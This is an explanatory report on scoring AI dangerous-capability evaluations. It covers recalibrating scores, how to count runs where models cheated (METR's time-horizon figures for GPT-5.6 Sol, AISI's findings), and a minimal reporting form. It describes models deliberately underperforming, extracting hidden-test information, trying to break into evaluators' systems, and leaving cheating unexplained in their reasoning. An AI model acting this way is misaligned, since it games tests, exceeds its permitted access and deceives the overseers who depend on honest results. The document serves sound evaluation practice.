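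Transforms are of little use here, because they can only credit ability that the output contains. If a model that could get 90% of the answers right chooses to get 40% right, its wrong answers may look like anyone else's. An exception is a score well below chance. A model that gets 5% on several hundred four-option questions, with readable answers throughout, probably knows many of the right answers and is avoiding them. (Primus-Merged's 0.3% had a duller explanation, so the evaluator should check the format first.)

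Evaluators who rank forecasters have good reason to allow only increasing recalibration maps. In a dangerous-capability test, decreasing maps make sense too, because consistently backwards answers are evidence of knowledge that a misuser could exploit by reversing the answers.

Otherwise, evaluators have to change the model's behaviour, for example by fine-tuning, which is one of the techniques the Code lists. If training on a few right answers greatly improves a model's score on unrelated questions, the model probably had the ability already, particularly if the same training does little for a weaker model. Reading what the model writes about the test is less reliable because, as the International Network points out, a model may be aware of an evaluation without mentioning it.

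### Runs in which the model cheated

Models can also score too high by cheating, for example by finding the answers in a file that the evaluator forgot to remove. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, judges cheating by the evaluator's intent, so a solution the evaluator didn't intend can make the score invalid even if the model broke no explicit rule. Such solutions can also put models that keep to the spirit of the instructions at a disadvantage.

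An evaluator who finds cheating can count it in several ways, which produce different success rates. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, with 50 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 20 cheats. Its success rate is 50% if cheats count as failures, 70% if they count as successes and 62.5% if the evaluator leaves them out. In guidance NIST published in late 2025, the US center advises that evaluators may discard cheating runs when they are rare, and might have the scorer automatically mark them as failures when they are common.

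METR (2026) had to make this choice when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when a model succeeds at it half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. For example, in some runs it used intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests.

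| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. METR based its conclusion that the model was not far beyond its rivals on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review the report, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

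Counting cheats as failures is a sensible standard rule because it doesn't credit the model with work it never did. But it can understate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. The 11.3-hour figure is therefore closer to a lower bound than to the upper bound that evaluators look for in a dangerous-capability test.

In a cybersecurity test, cheating may itself demonstrate a dangerous capability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, and the model deserved no credit for the assigned task. But if the attempt had succeeded, recording only a failure would have left out strong evidence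 of hacking skill.

A rule for handling cheating also depends on the evaluator's ability to detect it. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and says that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated them. It adds that the cheating rates from its automated monitor are lower bounds. When AISI asked models that had tried to cheat about their action, they called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more helpful. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 left no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases.

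The rate of attempted cheating is also a safety figure, and it describes behaviour, so evaluators should report it before discarding any runs. If they drop the 20 cheating runs in the example and publish only the 62.5%, readers won't learn that one attempt in five was dishonest.

### Does generous scoring exaggerate the risk?

If evaluators resolve every doubt in favour of greater ability, harmless models will look dangerous. They might accept a vague answer, count the best of eight attempts, assume that the model knew the right answer whenever it refused, and choose the prompt that worked best. Each choice is defensible by itself, but together they could produce a score that no attacker could match. Developers might then delay useful products needlessly, and after a few false alarms people would stop listening to warnings. For example, a headline reporting a time horizon of over 270 hours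 would have caused alarm about a model that METR considers close to its rivals.

The best reply is to publish a range and say what each end assumes. In the 200-question example, the score is 30% if all the missing answers are wrong and 60% if they are all right. If the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 70%, this model stays below the threshold however refusals are treated. If the threshold is 20%, the model exceeds it even if all the missing answers are wrong. The evaluator needs to examine the unreadable replies and rerun the refused questions only if the threshold is between 30% and 60%. In the example, doing so moved the estimate to 48%.

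A range like this covers only the uncertainty about missing answers. Better elicitation could still turn some of the 80 wrong answers into right ones, so 60% is not an upper limit on what the model can do. Some ranges are also too wide to support a conclusion on their own. METR had to reach its conclusion by other means because its range ran from 11 to over 270 hours, but readers could see the range and understand why.

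It is better to apply caution when deciding how to act than when scoring the model. If missing a dangerous ability would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should act once the probability of that ability exceeds about 5%. The developer can apply that threshold to an honest estimate. If the evaluator has already inflated the score to be safe, the developer may count the same caution twice, and readers can't tell how much of the score is due to the model.

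### A minimal reporting form

Five lines are enough to show what a transform did to a safety figure. The first two examples below use published results, and the last uses the invented 200-question test.

| | Primus-Merged on RedSage-Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | Invented dangerous-capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw figure | 0.3% (exact match) | Over 270 hours (cheats pass) | 30% |
| Transformed figure | 80.0% (prefix match) | 11.3 hours (cheats fail) | 36% after reading unclear replies; 48% after also rerunning refusals |
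| Fitting data | None | None, but the rule depends on detecting cheats | None |
| Exclusions | None | None; 71 hours if METR leaves out the cheats | None; 43% without the 60 missing answers |
| Who could apply the transform in use | Anyone who reads the reply | Someone who can inspect the whole run | Any reader for the 36%; for the 48%, only someone who can get past the safeguards |

In METR's case, the raw figure is higher, so there is reason not to assume that raw scores are the cautious choice. The invented test also mixes a transform with elicitation, because going from 36% to 48% required new answers from a different version of the model. The form should keep the two steps separate.

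The line about fitting data matters most for calibration, because it lets users see at once whether they have comparable labels of their own.

Filling in the form takes little extra work if the evaluator has kept the outputs. UK AISI's evaluation library can produce several scores from a single run. But current practice is well short of this. Berriche and colleagues checked nine settings, such as the extraction rule and the denominator, on each of eight benchmarks, and found that nobody could reproduce 44 of the 72 from the documentation alone. They recommend that every benchmark release include the working extractor or judge, the denominator policy and the rate of invalid replies.

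Evaluators often can't publish the questions or transcripts from a dangerous-capability test, because these might help an attacker or spoil the test for later models. NIST suggests sharing configurations and review methods instead. The five lines also contain no dangerous details, so a developer can include them even in a redacted summary.
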